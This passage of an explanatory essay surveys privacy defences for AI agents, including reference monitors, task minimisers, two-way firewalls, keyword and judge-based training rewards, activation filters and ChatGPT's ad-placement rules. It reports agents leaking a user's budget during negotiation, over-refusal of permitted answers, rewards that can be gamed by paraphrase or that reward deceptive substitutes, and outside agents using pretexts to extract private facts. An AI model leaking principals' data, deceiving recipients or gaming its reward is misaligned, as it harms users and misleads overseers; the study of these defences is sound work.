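The function's inputs resemble the five parameters of contextual integrity but don't match them exactly. The destination is the recipient, and the datum belongs to an information type. The purpose states part of the transmission principle and covers much of what Datta wanted from a sixth parameter for use. The function can leave out the sender, because the agent always sends the call. It also leaves out the data subject, so the label on the source would have to record whether an illness is the user's or a friend's. The function adds the field, which isn't in the theory but is useful because a gym may show the notes field to all its staff.

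### Checking the call before it goes out

A reference monitor can enforce this function without relying on the model. In the design by Dong and colleagues, a developer registers each tool, fixing who receives its data and which fields it may use. The current task supplies the purpose, and each protected fact carries a label with its source and permitted uses. Nothing the model writes can change these settings, so the monitor applies the same rules even if a misleading document alters the model's output.

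When the model proposes a call, the monitor searches every field for protected facts and applies the policy. It can permit the call, remove a fact, replace it with an approved substitute, ask for confirmation or block the call. Blocking takes priority over the other actions. A confirmation covers only the exact call the person saw, so the agent can't get approval for one message and then send another.

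The reported results are limited. The researchers replayed calls from 12 of their sessions, and the monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second check, the rules allowed three of the calls to include the user's occupation, and the monitor let those three through and blocked the other nine. So the monitor follows its own rules on prepared examples. The paper also describes a comparison with eight other defences but reports no results for that comparison.

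The harder problem is recognising a fact. The monitor checks for exact values, planted marker strings and conclusions that a developer has registered in advance. It would catch "pregnant" in the notes field but miss "expecting" or "baby due in the summer". The invented users each had four labelled facts, whereas the gym user mentioned her pregnancy in passing. The monitor therefore has the same labelling problem as the logical formulas of 2006.

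### Facts that shape a field without appearing in it

An agent can also reveal a fact through a choice. If a shop's agent offers the "premium" tier only to customers with high incomes, including "premium" in a tool call reveals something about the customer's income to the recipient, even if the number never appears. The monitor can catch this if a developer has registered that the tier depends on income. It could then allow "premium" in a call about financing and block it in a call about marketing.

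Dong and colleagues looked for unregistered dependencies by changing one fact and keeping everything else the same. They gave two DeepSeek models a user with an income of $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, prohibited any use of the income, and repeated each case five times under two levels of pressure. Then they checked whether the product tier changed with the income.

The tier was "standard" in all 60 calls, so the test found no sign of hidden influence. Comparing whole calls would have been misleading because the models varied their wording each time. Of the 60 pairs with different incomes, 58 differed somewhere, but so did all 120 pairs with the same income.

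A negative result like this could also mean the test can't detect anything. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the policy allowed the tier to depend on income, and both models chose the matching tier in all 30 calls. This makes the negative result credible, but only for these two models and this task.

A developer could test a gym agent in the same way, by running the same errand for a user who is pregnant, a user with a sprained ankle and a user who gives no reason. If the agent picks a low-impact class only for the pregnant user, the class field carries information about the pregnancy. This may not be a violation, since she may want that class. The test needs many repetitions, so it is suited to examining an agent before release rather than checking a single call.

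### Limiting what the agent sees

Another approach is to keep unnecessary facts away from the model that talks to outsiders. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. Before any outside party has sent a message, a minimiser reads the user's task and selects the facts the task requires. A second model then talks to the outsider with access only to those facts, so an outsider who tricks it can't extract any others.

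In their test, an outsider asked for one fact at a time. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the facts it should have when the outsider simply asked, but only 45% when the outsider invented a pretext. With the minimiser, the agent withheld 97% in both cases, but it shared only 89% of the facts it should have shared, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent when nobody tried to trick it. The models are old, but the design doesn't depend on a model's ability to resist persuasion, so it may still be worth using with newer ones.

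The minimiser needs a specific task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as health care, protection fell from 97% to 69%. If an outsider has a legitimate question that the task didn't cover, such as a doctor's question about exercise, the system can refer it to the user.

The gym request would bypass the minimiser, though, because the system passes the user's task unchanged to the model that talks to the outsider, and this task includes the words "I'm eleven weeks pregnant". The system would first need a step that separates the errand from the reason for it.

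*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for both directions. One reduces the detail in the user's data before the assistant reads it, so a home address might become "the Paris area". The other converts each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night, and drops the rest. If a travel company's agent uses a pretext to ask for the user's prescriptions, the assistant never sees the request because no field exists for it.

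A language model used example conversations to write the rules for both filters, with separate rules for travel, property and insurance. In line with contextual integrity, the rules let the assistant mention an allergy to a travel company but not to an estate agent.

The researchers then had outside agents try to extract private facts. Averaged over the three areas, the filters cut the success rate of these attempts against GPT-5 from 85% to 10%. In the travel tests, 21% to 29% of attempts succeeded with only one filter, compared with 8% with both. GPT-5's travel plans were about as complete with the filters as without them.

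Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their filters with their own version of the minimiser. Attempts to obtain private data succeeded 67% of the time against the minimiser and 5.5% against the filters, mainly because the minimiser either shares a fact in full or withholds it. For example, it can't give a travel agent a rough budget without the exact figures.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The minimiser worked from a broad description of travel planning, and it is known to do poorly when the task is vague. The test also used the same two invented users whose conversations had produced the filters' rules. This gave the filters only a small advantage, because they did nearly as well for two other users.

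The filters still failed when a rule allowed too much detail. In one case, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In others, a permitted field such as "recent claim history" contained free text with exact items and amounts. Several vague facts can also identify someone when combined, but the filters treat each fact separately.

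### What each design needs in advance

Li and Xu propose a fourth design, which rewrites the fields of a call instead of blocking it. A weather query that contains the name and address of a cancer hospital becomes a query for "New York, NY". On 307 calls from three models, this reduced what they call "privacy cost" by 81% to 92%. This score weights each sensitive item by its type and by how far the recipient can be trusted. It counts only items the program detects, and the program's basic version detected just 44% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

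All four designs depend on somebody's decisions before the errand starts:

| Design | What someone must specify | Free text | Paraphrase | Unforeseen purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor | Every protected fact, its permitted uses, and each tool's fields | Searches it for known values only | Misses it | Blocks protected facts until someone adds a rule |
| Minimiser | The exact task, and the user's data as labelled facts | Not designed for it | Can't reveal withheld facts, except by guessing from others | Asks the user |
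| Filters in both directions | Example conversations for each area of life | Passes on details in permitted fields | Can't reveal withheld facts, except by guessing from others | Drops requests that fit no field |
| Rewriting fields | How much detail each tool needs | Needs another model to judge message bodies | Misses whatever it doesn't detect | May remove something the task needs |

For the household agent, combining designs makes more sense than relying on one. A minimiser could withhold the pregnancy from most errands, and a monitor could check the few calls that may include it. Neither would be reliable for the notes field, because nobody can list every way to describe a pregnancy. The safest rule is to leave that field empty unless the user dictates its contents.

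Dropping unexpected requests can also do harm. If the gym's system sends a question about whether a member has any condition that makes exercise unsafe, a filter with no field for it would discard it. An agent should pass such questions to the user. Developers could instead train models to judge these cases, but training wouldn't give the fixed limits that a separate program can.

### When the query is the disclosure

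All these checks work best when the sensitive fact is unnecessary, but some calls can't work without it. In Li and Xu's trial of 20 errands, the four failures were all map searches that failed because the program had removed an address the user needed. An agent also can't search for maternity leggings without telling the search tool's operator that somebody wants them.

The operator may earn money from that search. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, November 2026) is a census of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 101,363 servers that anyone could access, 579 (0.57%) showed some evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't see behind logins and sent only a limited set of queries.

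They then tested whether the ads depended on what the agent asked. They queried 171 tools on two topics, with and without a change of intent, such as adding "buy" and "online", and repeated each query five times. They measured the overlap between two sets of ads as the number of ads in both sets divided by the number in either. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40.

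For 45% of the tools, however, the topic made no difference to the ads, while 29% replaced nearly all their ads when it changed. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys. A tool that adds such links to ordinary search results will show different ads for prams and for running shoes without building a profile of anyone. The researchers didn't test whether operators keep personal details from the queries, pass them on or use them to choose ads.

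Even so, the query goes to a business that profits from knowing what the user wants to buy, and the user may not realise this. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. For this user, a search for maternity leggings can be a disclosure to a marketer, even though the agent did exactly what she asked.

A series of ordinary queries can reveal more than a single query does. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, had agents run errands for 1,000 invented users with real tools, then asked a language model to infer 17 facts about each user from the tool calls alone. The model was right 18% of the time when it guessed without any calls, 26% after seeing the calls from one errand, and 33% after four linked errands. It almost never recovered names or phone numbers, but its guesses about religion were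 right half the time.

Those gains are modest, and they may overstate the gains for real users, because the model that invented the errands had read each user's full profile. The fields the agent filled in revealed more than the results it received. An agent could therefore reduce the risk by making its queries less specific and preventing any one operator from linking a user's errands. Duan and colleagues suggest both measures but haven't tested them.

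A reference monitor can't control what happens to a query after releasing it. The function may allow "maternity leggings" to go to a shopping tool for the purpose of finding leggings, but the monitor can't stop the tool's operator from using the words for something else. It could block sensitive queries to operators that use them for advertising, if someone keeps a reliable list of those operators.

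## Prompting and training models to judge what to share

A language model can recognise many descriptions of a pregnancy that a keyword search would miss, so developers also try to improve the model's own judgement. They can give it better instructions, train it on examples, or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Instructions work with any model, but the other methods need access to the model itself.

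### Instructions and checks at run time

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that makes an agent review what it is about to share and requires no retraining. The model first lists the information flows involved, with all five parameters for each. It then marks each flow to be allowed or withheld and gives a reason. A developer can add fixed rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. In the gym example, the model would list the change of class and the pregnancy as two flows, and could allow the first while withholding the second.

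On PrivacyLens, the test in which an agent must write the final message, the module cut the share of cases in which GPT-4o leaked information from 33.1% to 8.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's share from 36.1% to 7.3%. Microsoft reports that agents could still complete their tasks but gives no figures.

The researchers also built a live version of the test, in which agents use working tools such as Gmail and Notion. The table shows leakage rates for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The general prompt was an instruction to be discreet and respect privacy.

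| Test | General privacy prompt | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, prepared records | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, prepared records | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

In the live tests, PrivacyChecker removed 72% of the leaks with two tools but only 42% with three. A likely reason is that more tools return more facts, and the model can only judge flows it has listed.

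Simpler instructions help strong models too. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) tested several models on 200 tasks with and without a privacy instruction. It counted responses as clean if they leaked no sensitive information and included everything the task needed. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's share of clean responses from 63% to 71% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58% to 64%, although Opus also left out needed facts more often (16.5% of responses, up from 10.8%). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did not improve.

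The gains for frontier models are further evidence against the "everything or nothing" claim in the CIMemories abstract, which Schneier quotes.

Some mistakes come from missing context, which a model can't get from an instruction to be careful. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi (2025) used models' stated reasons to identify what was ambiguous about a case, then filled in the missing details, which raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. An agent that doesn't know whether "Sam at the gym" is an instructor or a salesperson should find out before it mentions a health condition.

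### A reward for the right words

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same task, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lan et al. applied this method to open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives the full account.

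GPT-4 wrote the 729 examples, of which 590 served for training and 73 for the final test. Each example contains a task, a set of facts, and keywords marking which facts the message should include and which it should leave out. The facts have neutral labels such as "background", because a label like "private conversations" would give away the answer. The model must first reason about whether each fact is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then write the message. The program scores only the message:

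> R = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. If the pregnant user's surname is Reed and she wants to move from Tuesday to Thursday, the required keywords are "Reed", "Tuesday" and "Thursday", and the restricted ones are "pregnant" and "nauseous".

| Message to the gym | Calculation | Reward |
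|---|---|---|
| Please move Ms Reed from Tuesday to Thursday. | 3/3 − 0/2 | 1 |
| The same, "because she's pregnant" | 3/3 − 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The same, "because she's pregnant and nauseous" | 3/3 − 2/2 | 0 |
| Ms Reed can't come. | 1/3 − 0/2 | 0.33 |
| Please move Ms Reed from Tuesday to Thursday, as she's expecting. | 3/3 − 0/2 | 1 |

The last message reveals the pregnancy and still gets full marks, because the program checks only for exact words. An empty message would score 0, the same as one that reveals everything.

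Training still helped on the test examples. The share of messages with every required keyword and no restricted one rose from 30% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24% to 73% for Mistral-7B. Utility (here, the share of messages with every required keyword) rose for most models but fell from 67% to 64% for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest. There were too few test examples for small differences to mean much.

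The more important result is on PrivacyLens, which has longer records and detailed tool use that the training examples lacked. A language model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each cell lists the results for the original model, the model with the reasoning prompt alone, and the model after training, in that order.

| Model | Leakage rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9%, 28.8%, 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
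| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3%, 44.8%, 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9%, 42.8%, 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2%, 21.3%, 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |

The prompt alone made Mistral leak much less but also made it much less useful. Training restored its usefulness with little loss of privacy. Among Llama's helpful answers, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. Its overall leakage rate seems not to have improved, but that rate started low because Llama seldom did the task properly. Training therefore helped, though a third of the two Qwen models' messages still leaked something afterward.

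A developer can shift the balance by weighting the two halves of the reward differently. In Lan's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, weighting restricted keywords a quarter as heavily as required ones gave a leakage rate of 38.5% on PrivacyLens and a helpfulness score of 2.12. Reversing the weights lowered leakage to 32.3% and helpfulness to 2.01. In *It Takes Two*, Park, Yeo and colleagues (2026) propose to avoid this trade-off with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

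### Labels from people

GPT-4 labeled which details were private in Lan's examples, and some of the labels were wrong. Tamber and colleagues found 37 examples (5.1%) in which the reward contradicts itself. One hotel booking lists "250 attendees" as both required and restricted. A message to a spa is supposed to leave out "Deep Tissue Massage", the treatment the customer is asking about. About a tenth of the restricted keywords have four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", and could match unrelated text.

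Tamber and colleagues' own dataset replaces these lists with people's judgements. It has 1,350 scenarios, each with two messages that agents wrote for the same task. The 599 annotators marked whether each message leaked something or left out something relevant, chose the better message of each pair, and explained why. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food. An annotator rejected the message that included the families' medical notes, because the officer needed only names, family sizes and registration numbers.

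During training, the model writes four new messages for a task, and a frozen copy of the original model judges them in pairs. The judge uses the two older messages, with the annotators' labels and explanations, as guidance on what is sensitive in this scenario. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. Very short messages lose points, because otherwise the model could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

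The table compares this reward with two others on the 200 test scenarios. The second is a separate reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. It scores new messages without annotations.

| Training of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Leaked | Left out something needed | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Lan's keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
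| Judge with human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The separate reward model had no labels for omissions, and the model trained with it omitted more than before. Training with the judge, which was given the annotations, produced a model that leaked half as often as the original and omitted slightly less. It is still a weak assistant, since two thirds of its messages leak information or omit something they should include.

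The human labels did better than Lan's reward, but the comparison is uneven because each reward came with its own training data, and the test scenarios resemble Tamber and colleagues' data, not Lan's. For another model, Qwen3-8B, the gap in clean messages was only 2.4 percentage points, or about five messages in 200. The same kind of judge made the models worse when it had no annotations to consult. This is better evidence for the human labels, because it shows that they contributed something the judge lacked.

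People's labels have limits too. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a message leaked information, and a single reward doesn't reflect their disagreement on the rest. The annotators also didn't see the agent's full records, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact.

The selection of scenarios creates another gap. The models that wrote the scenarios kept producing medical stories, so the researchers capped each subject at 25%. They also dropped stories that used words such as "prenatal" but didn't list healthcare as a subject. The filter makes the data more varied, but it may have removed cases like the gym booking, where a health fact comes up unexpectedly.

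### Training against an opponent

Sometimes the person an agent is negotiating with wants the user's private information. A landlord who learns a tenant's maximum budget can charge exactly that. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a lease.

Huang and colleagues train models against a second language model that plays the landlord, the insurer or the official. This opponent sees only the conversation and tries to work out the user's private facts from the agent's reply. A judge then compares its guesses with the facts. The reward is:

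> R = U − 0.5 × L

U is how far the reply advances the user's task, from 0 to 1. L is the share of the protected facts that the opponent recovered, with serious facts weighted up to three times as heavily as minor ones. The opponent doesn't learn during training.

This reward can penalize a disclosure even when it is paraphrased. Suppose the user's agent tells a gym salesperson that she can't do hot yoga until spring, and the protected facts are her pregnancy (weight 3) and her budget (weight 1). If the judge decides that the opponent has two thirds recovered the pregnancy and learned nothing about the budget, L is (3 × 0.67 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.5. A reply that fully served the task would then score 0.75, but a search for "pregnant" would not have flagged it.

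The table shows the results on single replies. Leakage here is the average value of L, not a share of test cases.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8, with no special training, had 11.3% leakage and 65.8% utility. Utility may have risen partly because it includes protecting the user's bargaining position, which a leak can weaken. When the researchers removed the opponent's guessing step and compared replies directly with the list of private facts, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher.

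The two models tested also kept over 80% of their reduction in leakage against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent not used in training. On PrincipalBench, a test by other researchers, the trained Qwen3-4B harmed the user's interests in 12% of cases, down from 42%. But its leak failures fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%, so the large privacy gains may not carry over to other kinds of task.

The weight of 0.5 is a value judgement, because it ranks a reply that completes the task but reveals every protected fact (0.5) above a refusal that reveals nothing (0). That ranking may suit a price negotiation, but many users would rather miss a gym class than have every protected fact revealed to the gym.

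Loyalty to the user also differs from contextual integrity, whose norms sometimes entitle the recipient to a fact. An instructor who asks about conditions that make exercise unsafe has a good reason to know. Huang and colleagues accept that legal and safety duties come first, but they excluded cases in which the user must disclose something, so their models weren't trained to recognise them.

### Reading and changing the model's internal state

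Other methods leave the model's training alone and work with its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, use them to detect people who are trying to extract private information. They collect activations for malicious and ordinary requests and fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each number. For a new request with activations a and learned weights w, the filter calculates:

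> score = a · w

The filter flags the request if the score passes a threshold. This takes much less computation than having a second language model review every message. In long conversations, the filter also tracks how far the activations drift from turn to turn, since an attacker may spread the attempt over several harmless-looking questions.

Das and Fioretto report that the filter separates the two kinds of request accurately and balances safety against usefulness better than language-model reviewers. The loss in usefulness comes from mistakenly blocking legitimate questions. The filter would not help with the gym booking, though, because the agent volunteers the pregnancy without anyone trying to find out about it.

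Researchers can also change a model's activations. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* does this to make a model follow one user's wishes, such as a disabled guest's wish to keep their disability from a hotel even though sharing it would help with the booking. Attention heads are parts of a model that pick out which earlier words matter at each point. The method, called REPAIR, first finds the heads whose activations best predict whether the model should answer or refuse under the user's policy. For each new question, it combines those heads' predictions by vote. If the result is to refuse, it replaces the heads' output with the average from correct refusals. If the result is to answer, it shifts their output away from refusal.

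The test used 17 invented profiles and four policies, such as one that permits sharing only the user's name. The table shows two of the results. Over-sharing is the proportion of questions the model answered when it should have refused, and over-refusal is the proportion it refused when it should have answered.

| Model and policy | Method | Over-sharing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, contact details allowed | Policy in the prompt | 40.8% | 37.8% |
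| Gemma-3-4B, contact details allowed | REPAIR | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, health details allowed | Policy in the prompt | 6.8% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, health details allowed | REPAIR | 7.8% | 26.6% |

The study also reports that Qwen2.5-7B ignored the prompted policy in 51% of the cases where the policy should have changed its answer to a refusal. That figure overstates the problem because it counts every case in which the model did the same thing with and without the policy, including those where it correctly refused both times. The model's errors were mostly excessive refusals.

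REPAIR seems useful for small models that follow instructions poorly. It needs example questions with correct answers and access to the model's internals. Each question concerned a single field in a profile, so the results don't show whether REPAIR would work on the free text of an email.

### Saying something less specific

These methods mostly treat disclosure as a choice between sharing a fact and withholding it, but people have more options. *Say Something Else* aims to give the recipient enough to act on while revealing as little as possible, and compares three strategies. Suppression leaves the fact out, generalisation gives a true but vaguer version, and pseudonymisation replaces the fact with a plausible false one. An employee with a job interview might ask for Tuesday off without giving a reason, mention a personal appointment, or invent a visit to the dentist.

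Seven models wrote replies for 792 scenarios. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. In a separate role, it then tried to guess the private facts from the whole conversation. The score multiplies privacy by utility, where utility covers both the user's goal and the recipient's satisfaction:

| Strategy | Average score | Increase in exactly guessed facts after follow-up questions |
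|---|---|---|
| False substitute | 0.764 | 3.9 points |
| Leave the fact out | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| True but vaguer | 0.664 | 11.8 points |

The vaguer answer did worse than no protection because it reduced utility and often led the model to reveal the fact later. A vague reply narrows the possibilities and suggests that the sender is withholding something, so the recipient asks more questions and the model gradually discloses the truth. But the choice of strategy explained only 1% of the variation in scores. Nearly all the variation came from differences between scenarios, so no strategy is best in every scenario.

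The winning strategy, which the study calls "pseudonymisation", is to lie. The term comes from data protection, where it usually means replacing a name with a code. A researcher who receives coded records knows that the codes aren't names, but the employer believes the false answer about the dentist. The scoring rewards successful deception, because a recipient who doesn't know the answer is false will be satisfied with it.

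A false answer can harm the user. If the agent tells the gym that the pregnant user has a sprained ankle, the instructor may protect her ankle and give her exercises that are unsafe in pregnancy. The gym's database then holds a false health record, and the user has to keep up a story she didn't choose. If the instructor finds out, the user's reputation suffers.

The agent should let the user decide whether to tell an intrusive boss a white lie, which some people would defend. It can leave out the reason or say "for personal reasons", and pass follow-up questions to her instead of improvising. Passing on those questions would also address the main weakness of vague answers in the study, which was that the agent kept talking.

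Training for privacy doesn't have to encourage lying. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 500 replies from each of their models and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. But they didn't reward their models for seeming to have nothing to hide. Using the scoring from *Say Something Else* as a training reward might encourage lying.

### Norms or sensitive words

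A model could lower its leakage rate in most of these tests by learning to treat words such as "diagnosis" and "salary" as sensitive. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise existing defences in *Context Reasoner* for relying heavily on this kind of pattern matching, and train models to reason about legal compliance instead. A model that has learned only which words are sensitive will withhold a woman's pregnancy from her midwife, but will tell her employer about a change of gym class that hints at the pregnancy.

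Transfer to PrivacyLens is weaker evidence that a model has learned privacy norms than it first appears. Every scenario in the benchmark contains something to withhold, so a model that was cautious about all medical and financial details would have a lower leakage rate. The helpfulness score discourages refusals, but a model can be helpful in these scenarios without sharing any sensitive facts.

Lan also compared Qwen2.5-7B's judgements with people's on ConfAIde. For how sensitive different kinds of information are, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.67 after training. For whether a flow fits its context, it rose from 0.51 to 0.69 on one set of questions and stayed at 0.48 on the other. So the model learned something about sensitivity and perhaps about context.

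CIMemories offers a better test, because the same fact belongs in some of a user's messages and not in others. Tamber and colleagues ran it on their three models, which they had not trained on it. Nemotron's violations fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, while the share of needed facts it included rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. Both measures also improved for the two Qwen models, though violations fell by only 1.4 points for one of them. A model that just avoided sensitive words would probably have included fewer of the needed facts.

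This is the best evidence so far that training teaches more than vocabulary, but the gains are modest and the labels are doubtful. GPT-5.5 decided which facts each message needed. According to its labels, an employee explaining a change in productivity to a review committee needs to mention having become sober. A model that agreed with this label would score better without having learned a norm that most people hold.

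A more convincing test would use pairs of tasks that contain the same fact in the same words and differ only in the recipient or purpose, so that the right answer changes. In one task the user's agent books an antenatal check, and in the other it moves her gym class. The model would get credit only for sharing the pregnancy with the clinic and withholding it from the gym. If a model ignored the recipient and shared the fact with probability p each time, its chance of getting both right would be:

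> p × (1 − p)

This is never more than 25%, however cautious or open the model is. If the test scored each task separately, the same model would get half of them right.

Some pairs should involve facts that look harmless, such as a preference for low-impact classes, which an instructor needs to know but an employer doesn't. The training data should also leave out whole settings, so that gyms and clinics appear only in the test. Leaving out a transmission principle would make the test harder still. Lan's examples cover confidentiality, proportionality and consent, so a researcher could train on the first two and test on the third. None of the training studies described here reports an experiment like this.

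## How a conversation is used to choose an advertisement

Even if an AI assistant never mentions a user's pregnancy in messages to their gym, the company that runs the assistant can still make money from that information. The company already has the conversation and can use what the user wrote to choose the ad below the answer.

OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since 9 February 2026, at first only in the United States, and has published a good deal about how it chooses them.

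### From a message to an advertisement

Two of the company's help pages, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* for users and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* for advertisers, describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. The software checks the account. Ads can appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not for users whom OpenAI identifies as under 18.
2. It checks whether the conversation is one where ads may appear.
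3. It compares the conversation with the available ads, using each ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's "context hints".
4. An auction picks the winner.
5. The ad appears below the answer with a label, and the advertiser later sees totals such as views and clicks.

A context hint is a short description of what a product is and whom it suits. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* gives the example of a cushioned running shoe for beginners training for their first five-kilometre race. A yoga studio could describe its prenatal classes just as precisely. OpenAI treats the hints as evidence of relevance and doesn't guarantee that an ad will reach the people they describe.

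What the software knows about the user depends on a setting:

| Signal | Contextual advertising | Personalised advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has opened or hidden | No | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | No | Yes, unless the user switches them off separately |

A pregnancy that the user mentions in the current conversation can still be used to choose an ad when personalisation is off. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's privacy policy makes personalised ads in the European Union depend on consent.

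OpenAI describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", but doesn't publish the formula. In the textbook version, the highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up:

> score = bid × relevance
>
> price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a prenatal yoga studio bids $3 and a sportswear chain bids $5. If the software takes the pregnancy into account, the studio's relevance might be 0.8 and the chain's 0.3. The studio's bid times its relevance is 2.4, which beats the chain's 1.5, so the studio wins and pays $1.88 for a click. If the software ignores the pregnancy, the studio's relevance might fall to 0.2. The chain then wins by 1.5 to 0.6 and pays $2 for a click.

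The price per click is slightly lower when the software uses the pregnancy, but more people click on a relevant ad. If relevance is proportional to the chance of a click, the expected revenue each time the ad is shown is proportional to the runner-up's score. That score is 1.5 with the pregnancy and 0.6 without it, so OpenAI would earn two and a half times as much by using the pregnancy.

Advertisers don't receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, and Search Engine Land's *Study* notes that they can't see which conversations triggered their ads. The chat model can't see the ad unless the user asks about it. The ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tool results are different because the agent reads them along with everything else.

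### The placement rules as norms

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, excludes ads from conversations about a "sensitive health condition" of the user, a relative or a close friend, and from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. The software checks what the subject is, whether it is central, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A "passing reference alone" does not necessarily exclude ads.

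These rules resemble contextual norms. The data subject is the user or someone close to her, the information type is a sensitive condition, and the recipient is the ad system. The transmission principle is that the ad system may not use the condition as a reason to show an ad. The health rule does not cover a colleague's illness, but a broader rule on vulnerability covers any real person with a serious health condition.

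OpenAI hasn't published decisions on individual cases, so the judgements below are an interpretation:

| Message | May an ad appear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Move my gym class to Thursday." | Yes | It contains nothing sensitive |
| "I'm eleven weeks pregnant and nauseous, move my gym class." | Unclear | The class is the subject, but she discloses something personal |
| "I'm eleven weeks pregnant and bleeding. Should I skip the gym?" | No | Her own health is the subject |
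| "Which exercises are safe in early pregnancy?" | Probably | It asks for general advice and attributes no condition to anyone |
| "My sister had a miscarriage. Which flowers should I send?" | Probably not | It concerns a relative's health and grief, although she wants to buy something |

The second case depends on whether pregnancy counts as a sensitive health condition. A healthy pregnancy isn't an illness, but many people who are eleven weeks pregnant have told almost no one. The policy doesn't mention pregnancy, so the classifier's label determines how it is treated.

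The fourth case is more troubling because the rules protect a user who states her condition better than one who only asks which exercises are safe in early pregnancy. Someone who asks that is quite likely to be pregnant, so the question reveals nearly as much as the third one does.

The rules also concern where an ad appears. They keep ads out of the conversation about bleeding, but they don't settle whether the company can use that conversation, once it is in memory, to choose an ad beside next week's question about shoes. OpenAI's promise that advertisers never receive health information doesn't settle this either, because the company could use the information without sharing it. A norm for health facts should apply wherever those facts go, but a rule about placement stops applying when the conversation ends.

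### What OpenAI has changed since February

At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promised not to show ads near any sensitive or regulated subject, such as health, mental health or politics. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that contain medical, legal or financial advice, though it kept the ban for sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated its launch post three times without removing the original promise.

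The narrower rule introduced in April makes sense for someone comparing electric toothbrushes, who has little to hide but would be covered by a block on everything medical. A rule about a person's condition also fits contextual integrity better than a rule about a subject area. But the April rule makes much less sense for lists of symptoms, because people usually seek medical advice when something is wrong with them or someone they know.

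OpenAI can also now approve American advertisers case by case in nine health categories, including hospitals, health insurance, medical tests, dietary supplements and disease awareness campaigns. Outside the United States, it generally prohibits healthcare ads. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reported on 24 November that WebMD Ignite had started an advertising service for eligible American hospital groups in collaboration with OpenAI.

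The placement rules still apply to these advertisers, so a hospital can't put its ad beside a patient's account of her own tumour. The ad could appear beside a general question about treating tumours. The hospital presumably hopes to reach people who need treatment, and many of them will ask that kind of question.

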